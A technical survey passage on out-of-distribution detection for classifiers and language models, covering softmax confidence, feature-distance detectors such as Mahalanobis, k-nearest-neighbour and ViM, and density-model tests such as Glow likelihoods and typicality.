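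Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so nobody can scale an image indefinitely, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to images. To see how much protection this gives, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise until a model's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for the digit classifier and 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 classifier. They then forced the scaled images back into the permitted range. In each of the four models they tested, at least 98.7% of these images still got a confidence above 95%.

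The theorem applies more directly to sensor readings and laboratory values, which often have no such limits. A range check on the inputs would stop the most extreme cases before they reached the classifier. Not all classifiers have this problem. In a radial basis function network, the logits depend on the input's distance from the training points, and Hein and colleagues proved that the class probabilities become nearly equal when the input is far from all of those points.

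### Misses on ordinary foreign inputs

Scaled noise is an artificial test, but Li and colleagues, the critics who gave the cat-or-dog classifier example, measured misses on ordinary photographs. They tested 14 models, with ImageNet as the valid data, on three OOD sets, which contained new object classes (ImageNet-OOD), textures, and plants and animals (iNaturalist). FPR@95 averaged 66.5% for MSP and over 60% for the maximum logit, entropy and energy, so most of the OOD images passed. On images of striped textures, all four scores did about as well as chance.

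The results were worse on the language test. Li and colleagues used BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI data set to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on valid pairs. They then gave it pairs from SNLI, a data set based on image captions, and QNLI, which is based on questions about Wikipedia articles. FPR@95 was 95% to 96% on SNLI, about what a score unrelated to the input would achieve. On QNLI it was 83% to 88% in their detailed results, but above 92% in the main text.

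SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so its captions are a covariate shift, and an operator who only wants to stop inputs with no correct label would want them to pass. QNLI is a different task, deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, so passing its pairs is harder to defend.

### Uncertainty on valid inputs

The second premise fails whenever a valid input is ambiguous. A film with faint signs of pneumonia might get the logits 3, 3 and 0, which give an MSP of 0.49. The knee image, with logits −5, −2 and −6, has an MSP of 0.94. Any threshold on MSP that passes the pneumonia film also passes the knee image.

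ImageNet contains many such inputs. A photograph of a desk, for example, may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, all of which are ImageNet classes. Li and colleagues selected the validation images that human annotators had given several labels and compared them with ImageNet-OOD. The AUROC was about 0.6, so the scores barely separated photographs with several correct labels from those with none.

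In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) found the same weakness by running 21 detectors on 56 versions of one ImageNet classifier, each trained differently. MSP separated foreign images from valid images that the model classified correctly with an AUROC of 0.907, but the AUROC fell to 0.677 for valid images that the model misclassified. This gap was much smaller for detectors that use the model's internal features. MSP also separated correct from incorrect answers on valid images with an AUROC of 0.848, so it works largely as a detector of likely errors.

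The maximum logit reduces the problem, because two strong classes don't lower each other's scores. It is 3 for the ambiguous film and −2 for the knee, so it correctly ranks the film as more familiar. *ImageNet-OOD* found that the maximum logit's advantage over MSP came from ranking misclassified valid images as more familiar, not from ranking foreign images as more foreign. This removes false alarms but also lets more errors through.

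### The objection of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues attribute both failures to confusing label uncertainty with evidence that an input comes from a different distribution. Softmax probabilities express label uncertainty, or doubt about which of the known labels is correct. A gate has to detect inputs from a different distribution, and training a model only to tell known classes apart does not require it to learn how.

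In one experiment, a small network trained to tell cars from trucks labelled many pictures of dogs as trucks. Its confidence in those labels had almost the same distribution as for real trucks, so no score based on confidence could separate these dogs from the trucks.

They conclude that detectors built on such a classifier make errors that no change of scoring rule can remove. The example proves that this can happen, but not how often it does. In most of the image experiments the scores did far better than chance, so label uncertainty and foreignness often occur together. Whether they do so often enough for a particular gate depends on the inputs it receives, and can't be determined from the classifier's accuracy.

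A poor result can also come from a faulty test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes a detector that had an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of scanned documents, well below chance. The supposedly foreign class, memos, had been in the training data. When the model was retrained without the memos, the same detector scored 0.911. The detector measured how the model's internal features react to small disturbances rather than the model's confidence, but the same mistake would affect any score. This doesn't fully answer the objection, however. Balachandran found signs of such a leak in only one of 24 standard pairs of data sets, and that pair turned out to be hard but not leaked. In the corrected tests, detectors without access to OOD examples still did worse than a classifier trained on them, as Li and colleagues had found on other data.

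### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Bayesian methods do something similar within one network by treating its weights as uncertain and averaging its predictions over many possible values. Both are used in the hope that the predictions will agree on inputs like the training data and disagree on others.

The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction is the sum of two parts. The first is the average entropy of the members' individual predictions, which is high when the input is ambiguous. The second is the disagreement among the members, usually called epistemic uncertainty.

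| Input | Member A | Member B | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous film | 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Knee | 90/10 | 10/90 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

A gate that used disagreement as its score would pass the film and flag the knee, so this repair addresses the problem with the second premise. Li and colleagues object that it becomes weaker as the training set grows. With unlimited valid data, only one setting of the weights remains plausible, and the disagreement disappears even though foreign inputs still exist. When they trained a Bayesian last layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks, adding training data made detection worse and brought it closer to that of a single ordinary model.

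That experiment covers the case where the argument is strongest, because data can determine the weights of a single linear layer. A deep network may have many settings that agree on every valid input and differ on foreign ones, so the members of an ensemble might still disagree on foreign inputs. But they won't necessarily disagree about an image of a knee. If they all learned that a certain pale patch means pneumonia, they may all detect that patch in the knee and predict pneumonia.

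### Training on sample outliers

Developers can also train the model to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. In outlier exposure, they add images that belong to none of its classes to the training data and penalise the model unless it gives every class equal probability for each one. Li and colleagues did this with a CIFAR-10 classifier, using pictures of other objects as the outliers. Detection improved on most benchmarks with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which looked nothing like the training outliers.

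The improvement came with lower accuracy on valid images. On images with a covariate shift, such as blurred or noisy versions of the known classes, accuracy fell by over 10%. A model that has learned to give low confidence to a broad range of unfamiliar images may also give low confidence to an unfamiliar picture of a known class, such as a cat. A hospital that expects to change scanners could lose more from the drop in accuracy than it gains from the improvement.

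Hein and colleagues trained on random noise instead, altered at each step to make the model as confident as possible. The share of house numbers that the CIFAR-10 classifier passed fell from 78.3% to 11.8%, and its error on valid images did not rise. For the other objects in CIFAR-100, the share barely changed, from 71.5% to 71.1%. The model seems to learn from the noise to be less confident about inputs that lack the structure of photographs, but pictures of unfamiliar objects have that structure. Hein and colleagues didn't measure accuracy under covariate shift, so it is unclear whether training on noise avoids the loss of accuracy that Li and colleagues found. The theorem still holds for the retrained network, although the median factor needed to make it 99.9% confident about noise rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

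### Adding an "other" class

A more direct change is to give the classifier an extra label for inputs that fit none of its other labels. It then no longer has to choose between pneumonia and tuberculosis when given an image of a knee. Training examples for this label are hard to choose because the inputs it covers have no common appearance.

Li and colleagues trained a network on two valid classes, keyboards and porcupines, and a third class, "other", with cups and skyscrapers as examples. It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. Using only two kinds of outlier made the experiment a severe test, and a larger collection would cover more, but the method would still work best on foreign inputs that someone had foreseen. That may be enough in a hospital, where misfiled images of knees, hands and abdomens account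 for many of the likely mistakes, but it is much harder to list the foreign inputs that a car could meet on a public road.

### More accurate models

Detection might improve as classifiers become more accurate, without a separate fix. Li and colleagues compared 54 ImageNet models and found that the AUROC of MSP generally rose with accuracy, but varied more among models above about 75% accuracy. Some of the best results came from models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD was taken, so those models had already seen the kinds of image that the test treated as out-of-distribution.

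Krumpl and colleagues varied the training method while keeping the architecture and data fixed. Average detection performance across all 21 detectors rose with classifier accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard model, and then declined slightly. Some modern training methods, such as blending pairs of training images, raise accuracy but narrow the range of the maximum logits, so the values for valid and foreign images overlap more. A team that retrains its classifier for higher accuracy should test the gate again, even if the scoring rule hasn't changed.

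### The case for simple scores

Confidence is still useful. It takes almost no compute and can be very good at catching inputs far from the training data, as with the digit classifier and the photographs. More elaborate detectors have also struggled to beat it in some careful tests. *ImageNet-OOD* compared nine detectors on 13 networks, using new classes whose images came from the same source as those of the valid classes, so differences in style gave the detectors little help. The table shows four of the detectors. ASH-B is a more recent method that removes or simplifies part of the network's internal activity before computing the score.

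| Detector | AUROC, new classes from another source | AUROC, ImageNet-OOD | AUROC for catching errors, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.869 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.841 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.831 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.810 |

ASH-B leads by 5.5 points in the first column and falls slightly behind MSP in the second. The best of the nine detectors beats MSP by less than one point on ImageNet-OOD. MSP comes first in the last column, which covers failure prediction.

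One reason for the difference is that MSP reacts less to changes in style. In one example, the researchers zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, and the classifier still labelled it correctly. Before the zoom, both MSP and energy ranked the photograph as more familiar than 99% of the foreign images. Afterwards, the figure was 95.3% for MSP and 83.7% for energy. An operator who wants a gate to ignore such changes has reason to prefer MSP.

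The more recent comparison by Krumpl and colleagues is less favourable to MSP, which ranked among the lower detectors on average. Their eight OOD sets included digits, clothing and artificial images that differ from ImageNet in style as well as content, which probably favours detectors that react to style. The combination of detector and training method accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did on its own, so a ranking from one model may not carry over to another.

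Benchmarks built from varied photographs may also overstate how well every method works on narrower tasks. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that confidence-based and distance-based detectors both perform worse when all the training images come from a single domain, such as medical imaging. A high AUROC on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that the same detector would distinguish knee X-rays from chest X-rays.

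## Measuring distance in the model's internal features

A classifier computes its logits from the input's feature vector, a list of typically a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features, in its second-to-last layer. If a chest classifier turns 512 features into three logits, many inputs with different feature vectors end up with the same logits, and a gate that uses only the logits can't distinguish them.

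A distance-based detector computes the feature vectors of a reference set and scores each new input by how far its own vector is from them. It needs access to the network's internals, which the supplier of a bought model may not provide.

Distance between raw pixels would be a poor score. If a patient stands two centimetres further to the left, a large share of the pixels change, although the film shows the same chest. The general reason, according to Li and colleagues, is that every new input differs from all earlier ones in some respect, and only a few of those differences should make it count as foreign. A detector therefore needs a coarser description of the input that ideally keeps only the differences that matter. A classifier's features approximate this, since training makes them respond to whatever separates the classes.

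### The class-wise Mahalanobis detector

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) presents the best-known detector of this kind. Like the ellipsoid envelope, the detector uses the squared Mahalanobis distance, but it measures that distance from the mean of each class. Preparing the detector takes three steps.

1. Run the training images through the network and record their feature vectors.
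2. Average the vectors of each class c to get its mean, μ_c.
3. Subtract from every vector the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from all the differences.

The score of a new input with feature vector f(x) is its distance to the nearest class:

S(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

Suppose there are two features and two classes, with means (0, 0) for normal films and (8, 0) for pneumonia. Within each class, the features are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 0.25. The limit is 11.8, as for the two-variable ellipse.

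| Feature vector | Distance to normal | Distance to pneumonia | Score | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 2 | 50 | 2 | pass |
| (3, 0) | 9 | 25 | 9 | pass |
| (0, 2.5) | 25 | 89 | 25 | flag |
| (4, 0) | 16 | 16 | 16 | flag |

The last vector is halfway between the classes. If each class had the same number of films, a single ellipsoid around all the data would give it a score of 0, the same mistake as with the child halfway between the newborns and the adults.

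Lee and colleagues assume that the features of each class follow a normal distribution. They argue that if the classes are normal and share a covariance matrix, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, because a softmax classifier can also work on features with other distributions. They also found that labelling each image by its nearest class mean was about as accurate as using softmax. This is evidence that the class means are well placed, but the false-alarm rate depends on the tails of the distribution, and accuracy is a poor test of those.

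The table shows their results for a CIFAR-10 classifier, with house numbers as the foreign images.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.899 | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 0.967 | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 0.939 | 45.5% |
| with adjusted inputs | 0.983 | 7.7% |
| with several layers | 0.984 | 8.6% |
| with both | 0.991 | 3.6% |

The plain distance still missed nearly half of the house numbers, so most of the improvement came from two additions. The first changes each image very slightly in the direction that lowers its score, which widened the gap between valid and foreign images in these tests. The second adds up distances from several layers, using weights from a logistic regression fitted to validation samples.

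Dividing by the covariance matrix doesn't always help. Lee and colleagues found that it beat plain distance to the class means when the foreign images came from Tiny ImageNet. Li and colleagues used ImageNet features, with ImageNet-OOD as the foreign set, and found that detection improved steadily as they gradually replaced the estimated matrix with one that treats all directions alike.

### The k-nearest-neighbour detector

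*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) describes a detector that makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. The detector scales the feature vector of every reference input to length 1 and stores it. It scales a new input's vector the same way, then measures the distance from it to every stored vector. The score is the k-th smallest distance, where the designer chooses k.

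After this scaling, only the directions of the vectors matter, and two vectors at an angle θ are 2 sin(θ/2) apart. Suppose the three nearest reference vectors are at angles of 20°, 30° and 60° to the new one. Their distances are 0.35, 0.52 and 1.00, so with k = 2 the score is the second-smallest distance, 0.52.

A larger k makes the detector less sensitive to misfiled reference images but can cause false alarms on rare, valid cases. With k = 1, a single knee X-ray misfiled in the reference set could give later knee X-rays a low score. With k = 5, it would take five. But if the reference set has only three patients with right-sided hearts, k = 5 makes the detector measure the distance from a new patient with the same condition to an ordinary film, and it may raise a false alarm.

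*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes the same k-th distance for each reference point and sets the threshold at the value that a chosen share of these distances, such as 5%, exceed.

The main drawback of the nearest-neighbour detector is the storage and searching it requires. For 100,000 reference films with 512 features each, it stores 51 million numbers and compares each new film with every reference film. The Mahalanobis detector with three classes stores about 133,000 numbers, regardless of how many reference films there are. *ReMaD* (2026), a paper on adapting classifiers to new domains, rejects nearest neighbours for this task partly because the comparisons require a lot of computation with large data sets.

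### ViM, a hybrid of features and logits

Virtual-logit Matching (ViM), which Haoqi Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022, combines a distance in feature space with the logits. From the reference set, it stores the directions in which the features vary most and one scaling constant.

1. It measures the length of the part of the feature vector that those directions can't account for, called the residual.
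2. It multiplies the residual by the constant, which makes the result equal to the largest logit on average over the training data.
3. It adds the result to the list of logits, as if it belonged to an extra class, and applies softmax. The probability of the extra class is the score.

If the film with logits 2, 5 and 1 has a scaled residual of 5, the extra class gets a probability of 48%. For the knee with logits −5, −2 and −6, the same residual gives the extra class 99.9% because the other logits are so low. An input can therefore score high because of a large residual, low logits or both.

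Li and colleagues tested whether such combinations help, using ViM and their own simpler hybrid, which adds the normalised scores of MSP and the Mahalanobis detector. For some models, the simple hybrid beat both of its component scores on images of textures, so the two kinds of score sometimes make different mistakes. On iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD it had no clear advantage, and ViM didn't consistently beat the single scores either. Since a classifier computes its logits from the same features, any difference between inputs that is missing from the features is also missing from the logits.

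### Foreign inputs with the same features as valid ones

The clearest example of such a loss comes from a small network that Li and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks. The network classified those three with 95% accuracy. When given pictures of dogs, it produced feature vectors that overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

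A classifier trained on cats, airplanes and trucks can recognize cats by fur or legs alone. A dog has both, so its internal features may be close to a cat's. More pictures of the same three classes wouldn't necessarily help, because the network still wouldn't need to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs. The problem is worst for near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training data. A network trained to find pneumonia, for example, might represent a chest film and an abdominal film quite similarly if the difference never affected its training labels.

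### Relevant features lost among irrelevant ones

A detector can also fail even when the network has learned the feature that matters. Suppose valid inputs have independent, normally distributed features with a standard deviation of 1, and foreign inputs differ in only one of them, by three standard deviations. A detector that used that feature alone would have an AUROC of 0.97. Adding 511 irrelevant features lowers this to about 0.58, because the squared distance of a valid input from the mean then averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32, and the shift raises that average by only 9.

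To measure this effect in real networks, Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the features of four ImageNet classifiers, which replaces the features with new directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. They ran the analysis on the valid and foreign images together and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the Mahalanobis detector the highest AUROC on that foreign set. AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average.

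A real gate can't select directions this way, because it doesn't have the foreign inputs in advance. Reusing directions selected with another foreign set doesn't work well either. For one of the models, the 32 directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and iNaturalist images considerably worse. Some detectors, such as ViM and the relative Mahalanobis distance, try to find the irrelevant directions from valid data alone. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to the data as a whole from the distance to the nearest class. On ImageNet-OOD, both detectors did better than the plain distance for the ResNets, an older family of image networks. For the newer vision transformers, they barely helped or made detection worse.

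### What the oracle experiment bounds

To separate the two failures, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to tell valid images from foreign ones using their features. They tested it on images not used in training. They reason that a detector trained without foreign images can't be expected to beat one trained with them. They therefore attribute the oracle's error, measured as 1 minus its AUROC, to indistinguishable features and conclude that no scoring rule could remove it. For the vision transformers, picking the best directions closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis detector and the oracle.

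In the same test on twelve models of different sizes, larger models had less error on ImageNet-OOD, but the error fell very slowly with size. The largest was a version of DINOv2, a general-purpose image model trained without labels on a vast collection of internet images, and its oracle still had an error of over 5%. This is an error in ranking, not the share of foreign images that would pass a gate.

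Li and colleagues describe the oracle as a proxy for the best feature-based detector, but another detector could in principle beat it. If valid vectors form a tight cluster and foreign ones surround it in a ring, a linear oracle does no better than chance because no straight line separates them, while distance from the centre separates them perfectly. The experiments produced no case this extreme. On ImageNet-OOD, the best of six ordinary detectors scored below the oracle for every model.

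The more practical limit is that the oracle covers only the features it was given. Earlier layers of the same network may keep details that the last features have lost, and Lee and colleagues often got better results from them, including on Tiny ImageNet. A different model may also have learned features that the first one didn't. The three-class network did not need to distinguish cats from dogs, but a second network trained on many animals would probably represent the difference. A hospital could run such a network alongside its pneumonia classifier as a separate detector. The second network's features would have their own oracle error, which can't be inferred from the error measured on the first.

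### Deciding what is in scope for a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each layer, it computes a vector called a hidden state for every token. A detector can measure distances between hidden states just as it does between image features. But most language models have no list of classes, so the designer first has to decide which inputs count as valid.

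Measuring distance in a model's internal features is easiest for a product with a narrow purpose. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (Qian, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector for customer-service assistants built on an IBM platform, where each assistant's designer lists the requests it should handle. A question about an unsupported topic in the same line of business is out of scope even though it resembles the supported requests. The detector stores vectors for the example requests, finds the one nearest to a new request, and lowers the classifier's confidence according to the distance. Across eight collections of requests, the AUROC was 0.926, compared with 0.875 for the classifier's confidence alone. Some of that gain may come from labelled out-of-scope examples, which the detector also stores.

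For a general-purpose model, the training data don't give a usable definition of out-of-distribution (OOD). *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often keep those data secret, that the data are so broad that it is hard to find anything foreign to them, and that training has several phases with different data. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) defines an OOD input as one that differs from a reference set for the particular deployment, whether or not the model was trained on similar text. By that definition, a recipe is OOD for a bank's assistant even if the underlying model was trained on thousands of recipes.

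The choice of reference set determines what a flag means. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses a safety filter's training prompts, divided into safe and unsafe, and measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearer group. The OOD check is meant to flag prompts unlike any the filter was trained to judge. A familiar attack is close to the unsafe group, so it passes the check and the filter has to reject it. If the reference set contained only safe prompts, the same attack should be flagged. *LPDS* (2026) uses a much narrower set, of up to 200 responses in which the model correctly solved variations of a single problem. It measures how far other responses are from these in order to test the model's robustness, not to block anything.

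### Turning many tokens into one vector

A model produces one hidden state for each token in a text, and the usual way to get a single vector is to average them. Hofmann and colleagues show how averaging can hide the difference between valid and foreign texts. In their example, each valid text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each foreign text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both averages are close to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the two kinds of text. Their detector, AP-OOD, learns a set of directions from the reference texts. For each direction, it gives more weight to the tokens that match that direction and compares the text's weighted average with that of the reference set.

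They tested it on a model trained to summarise BBC news articles, using 100,000 of its training articles as the reference set.

| Foreign texts | Mahalanobis on averages: AUROC | FPR@95 | AP-OOD: AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.690 | 92.2% | 0.975 | 12.9% |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 0.864 | 64.0% | 0.985 | 5.8% |
| Reddit posts | 0.986 | 2.4% | 0.999 | 0.0% |
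| Chat conversations | 0.998 | 0.2% | 0.998 | 0.0% |

Averages were enough to catch chat conversations but missed most articles from other news publishers. An operator might want to let those articles through because they are only a mild shift, but Hofmann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a summariser trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with the sentence "All images are copyrighted".

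The improvement was much smaller for a model that translates English into French. When distances were measured on the input text, FPR@95 averaged 80.5% for the Mahalanobis detector and 75.3% for AP-OOD across eight out-of-distribution datasets, so both detectors missed most of the sentences they should have flagged.

### Distances that rank foreign texts as more familiar

In a preprint, Saghir, an independent researcher, found cases where distance did worse than chance. Saghir used nine numbers to summarise how a small language model's hidden states change from layer to layer for each text, and fitted the mean and covariance to 200 to 250 normal texts per task. On hate speech, the distance had an AUROC of 0.444. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine numbers, so they did contain some information about which texts were hateful.

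This happens because a group's average squared distance from the reference mean is the squared distance of its centre from that mean plus the spread of its members around the centre. For valid texts with nine features, the total is about 9, nearly all of it from spread. If a foreign group's centre is at a squared distance of 2 but its spread is only 5, its total is 7, and its members tend to look more familiar than valid texts. The hateful texts had this pattern, with a centre further away and a tighter spread.

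Artificially widening the spread of the foreign texts to match that of the normal texts raised the AUROC from 0.444 to 0.545. On spam, where the foreign texts had been more spread out than the normal ones, equalising the spreads lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. Reversing the score wouldn't work in general either, because five of ten earlier tests had results above chance and the other five were inconclusive.

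The preprint also shows how text length can inflate a result. One distance-based score separated spam from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 0.919, which fell to 0.530 when the comparison used groups of similar length. In the same check, the AUROC of Saghir's own nine-number distance rose slightly, from 0.828 to 0.848. Matching by length discards many messages, so the figures before and after describe somewhat different sets of texts.

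### Unsafe and unfamiliar requests

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. They used about 206,000 safe examples as the reference set for each of six language models, with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters, and tried to detect harmful requests, toxic language and adversarial attacks. They read the hidden state at the last token of the model's response, so a gate built this way could withhold an answer only after the model had generated it.

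The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC between 0.756 and 0.914, depending on the model. A linear classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples reached 0.972 to 0.993. At a 5% false alarm rate, the Mahalanobis detector missed between 36% and 74% of the unsafe cases.

One of their own detectors is designed to discard irrelevant features using only safe data. It rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands and keeps those that are most often active in the safe examples. It then measures the distance to the nearest of several clusters. Its AUROC averaged 0.904 over the five larger models, compared with 0.893 for the Mahalanobis detector. This small gain is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that relevant features are hard to select without foreign examples.

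The same detector's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750 when Chen and colleagues added harmless text from two sources missing from the reference set, because it often ranked this new text as more out-of-distribution than the unsafe text. Flagging text from a new source is correct for an OOD detector, but an operator who wanted to block only unsafe answers would count those flags as mistakes. Adjusting the scores within each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, raised the AUROC to between 0.962 and 0.986. Those examples came from the same sources as the test data, so the result doesn't show how the adjusted detector would treat a harmless topic that nobody had sampled.

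## Using probability density as the test

A classifier's logits and features depend on the labels it learned from, so they can lose whatever distinguishes a knee from a chest. A density model learns from the inputs without labels and estimates how densely the valid data fill each part of the input space. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed using such a model as a gate that rejects any input x whose estimated density p(x) is too low. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) describes how the designer can set the limit so that a chosen share of the valid distribution, such as 95%, has a density above it.

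The reasoning is that a classifier probably had few training examples in low-density regions, so its labels there are unreliable. For a long time nobody could test this on photographs, because no model estimated their density well enough. Deep generative models, which learn to produce new images like those in their training set, made the test possible.

### Density and bits per dimension

A probability density is probability per unit of length, area or volume. It can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability. If a value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.1, its density there is 10. The probability that it falls between 0.02 and 0.03 is the density times the width of that interval, 10 × 0.01, or 10%.

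The density of an image is usually an extremely small or large number, so researchers report its logarithm, the log-likelihood. They often convert it to bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D,

where D is the number of values in the image. Because of the minus sign, a lower figure means a higher density. The unit comes from data compression, where an ideal code stores an image of probability p in −log₂ p bits. An uncompressed pixel value takes 8 bits, so a model that needs 3.5 bits per dimension could compress the image to less than half its size.

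### The CIFAR-10 and house-number result

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested the proposal with Glow, a normalising flow. A flow converts an image's pixel values, through reversible steps, into an equally long list of numbers called a latent vector. Training pushes these vectors towards a standard normal distribution. The image's density is the density of its latent vector under that distribution, multiplied by a factor for how much the flow stretches the space around the image.

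| Glow trained on | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| | house numbers (SVHN) | 2.389 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 |
| | handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.833 |

In both cases the foreign images got the higher density. The gap for house numbers is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits for an image of 3,072 values, so a typical house-number image had about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical valid photograph. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUROC of 0.083 in a similar experiment, far below the 0.5 expected by chance.

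Besides Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues found the problem in another flow, in PixelCNN (which predicts an image one pixel at a time) and in a variational autoencoder (which models an image through a short random code). Glow also gave house numbers a higher density than valid images when they trained it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, or on ImageNet. The ImageNet model gave CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images a modestly higher density too. Averaging five models made almost no difference, and the gap was there throughout training, so stopping earlier wouldn't have removed it.

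The effect occurs in only one direction, which is a clue to its cause. A model trained on house numbers correctly gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density than house numbers.

### Simple images

Images of house numbers are simpler than photographs of animals and vehicles, and images of digits are simpler than images of clothing. Serrà and colleagues tested a model trained on CIFAR-10 on a dozen data sets. It assigned the highest densities to images of a single colour and the lowest to random noise. Across the data sets, the correlation between an image's log-likelihood and its compressed size was below −0.9.

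To test the effect directly, they took images of random noise and replaced blocks of pixels with their average. The density rose as the blocks got larger. But averaging also reduces the variance of the pixel values (to a quarter for blocks of two by two), so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of simplicity from that of low contrast. Nalisnick and colleagues had already shown that contrast affects density. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, and pulling either set of images towards mid-grey raised its density.

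Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the role of simplicity with a standard identity. If a model with density p scores data from a distribution Q, then

average of −log₂ p(x) = H(Q) + KL(Q‖p).

H(Q) is the entropy of the data, the smallest average number of bits any code could use to encode them. KL(Q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits needed because the model doesn't match Q. A gate should test the second term, but it measures the sum. For example, valid photographs might have an entropy of 3.3 bits per dimension and need 0.2 extra bits, while house numbers have an entropy of 1.5 and need 0.9 extra. The total would be 3.5 for the photographs and only 2.4 for the house numbers, even though the model fits the house numbers much worse. These splits are invented, because entropy is very hard to estimate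 for images.

On this account, even a perfect model of the valid data could fail. Lily Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argued in 2021 that the models are more likely at fault. If no house number could occur among the valid images, a perfect model would give every house number a density of zero. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the problem. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that house numbers would be impossible among the valid images, because even the slightest normally distributed noise in the pixels would make every image possible under both distributions.

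If simplicity is the problem, a gate can correct for it. Serrà and colleagues subtract the image's compressed size, also in bits per dimension, from the model's figure:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D − compressed size.

Suppose a valid photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 5.0 under an ordinary image compressor, while a house number takes 2.4 and 3.0. Subtracting the compressor's figure from the model's gives −1.5 for the photograph and −0.6 for the house number, so the house number now looks more foreign. The correction assumes that the model beats a general-purpose compressor by more on valid images than on foreign ones.

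With Glow, the correction raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. Images more like CIFAR-10 were harder to detect, with AUROCs of 0.736 for CIFAR-100 and 0.716 for Tiny ImageNet. With a version of PixelCNN, those two scores fell to 0.535 and 0.589. The Glow results are also somewhat inflated because the comparison used the model's own training images as the valid ones. The detector scored new CIFAR-10 images as more foreign than the training images 61.8% of the time, whereas a sound detector would do so 50% of the time.

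### Typical sets

A distribution may almost never produce samples near its densest point. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the origin, but typical samples lie about 55 away from it, the square root of the number of dimensions. The log density is about 2,200 bits higher at the origin than at that distance. Samples still don't land near the origin because the region around it has negligible volume compared with the shell at radius 55.

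Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that house numbers are in a similar position. The CIFAR-10 model never generates anything that looks like a house number, despite the high density it gives them. They therefore replace the one-sided limit with a test of typicality, which flags inputs whose log-likelihood is either too low or too high:

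flag if | average of −log p(x) over the batch − average over the training data | > ε.

The threshold ε comes from repeated random samples of held-out valid images. The test assumes that foreign inputs have unusually high or low log-likelihoods. The table shows the share of foreign batches the test flagged with Glow, at a false-alarm rate of at most 2%.

| Trained on | Foreign images | 2 per batch | 10 per batch | 25 per batch |
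|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| house numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | house numbers | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

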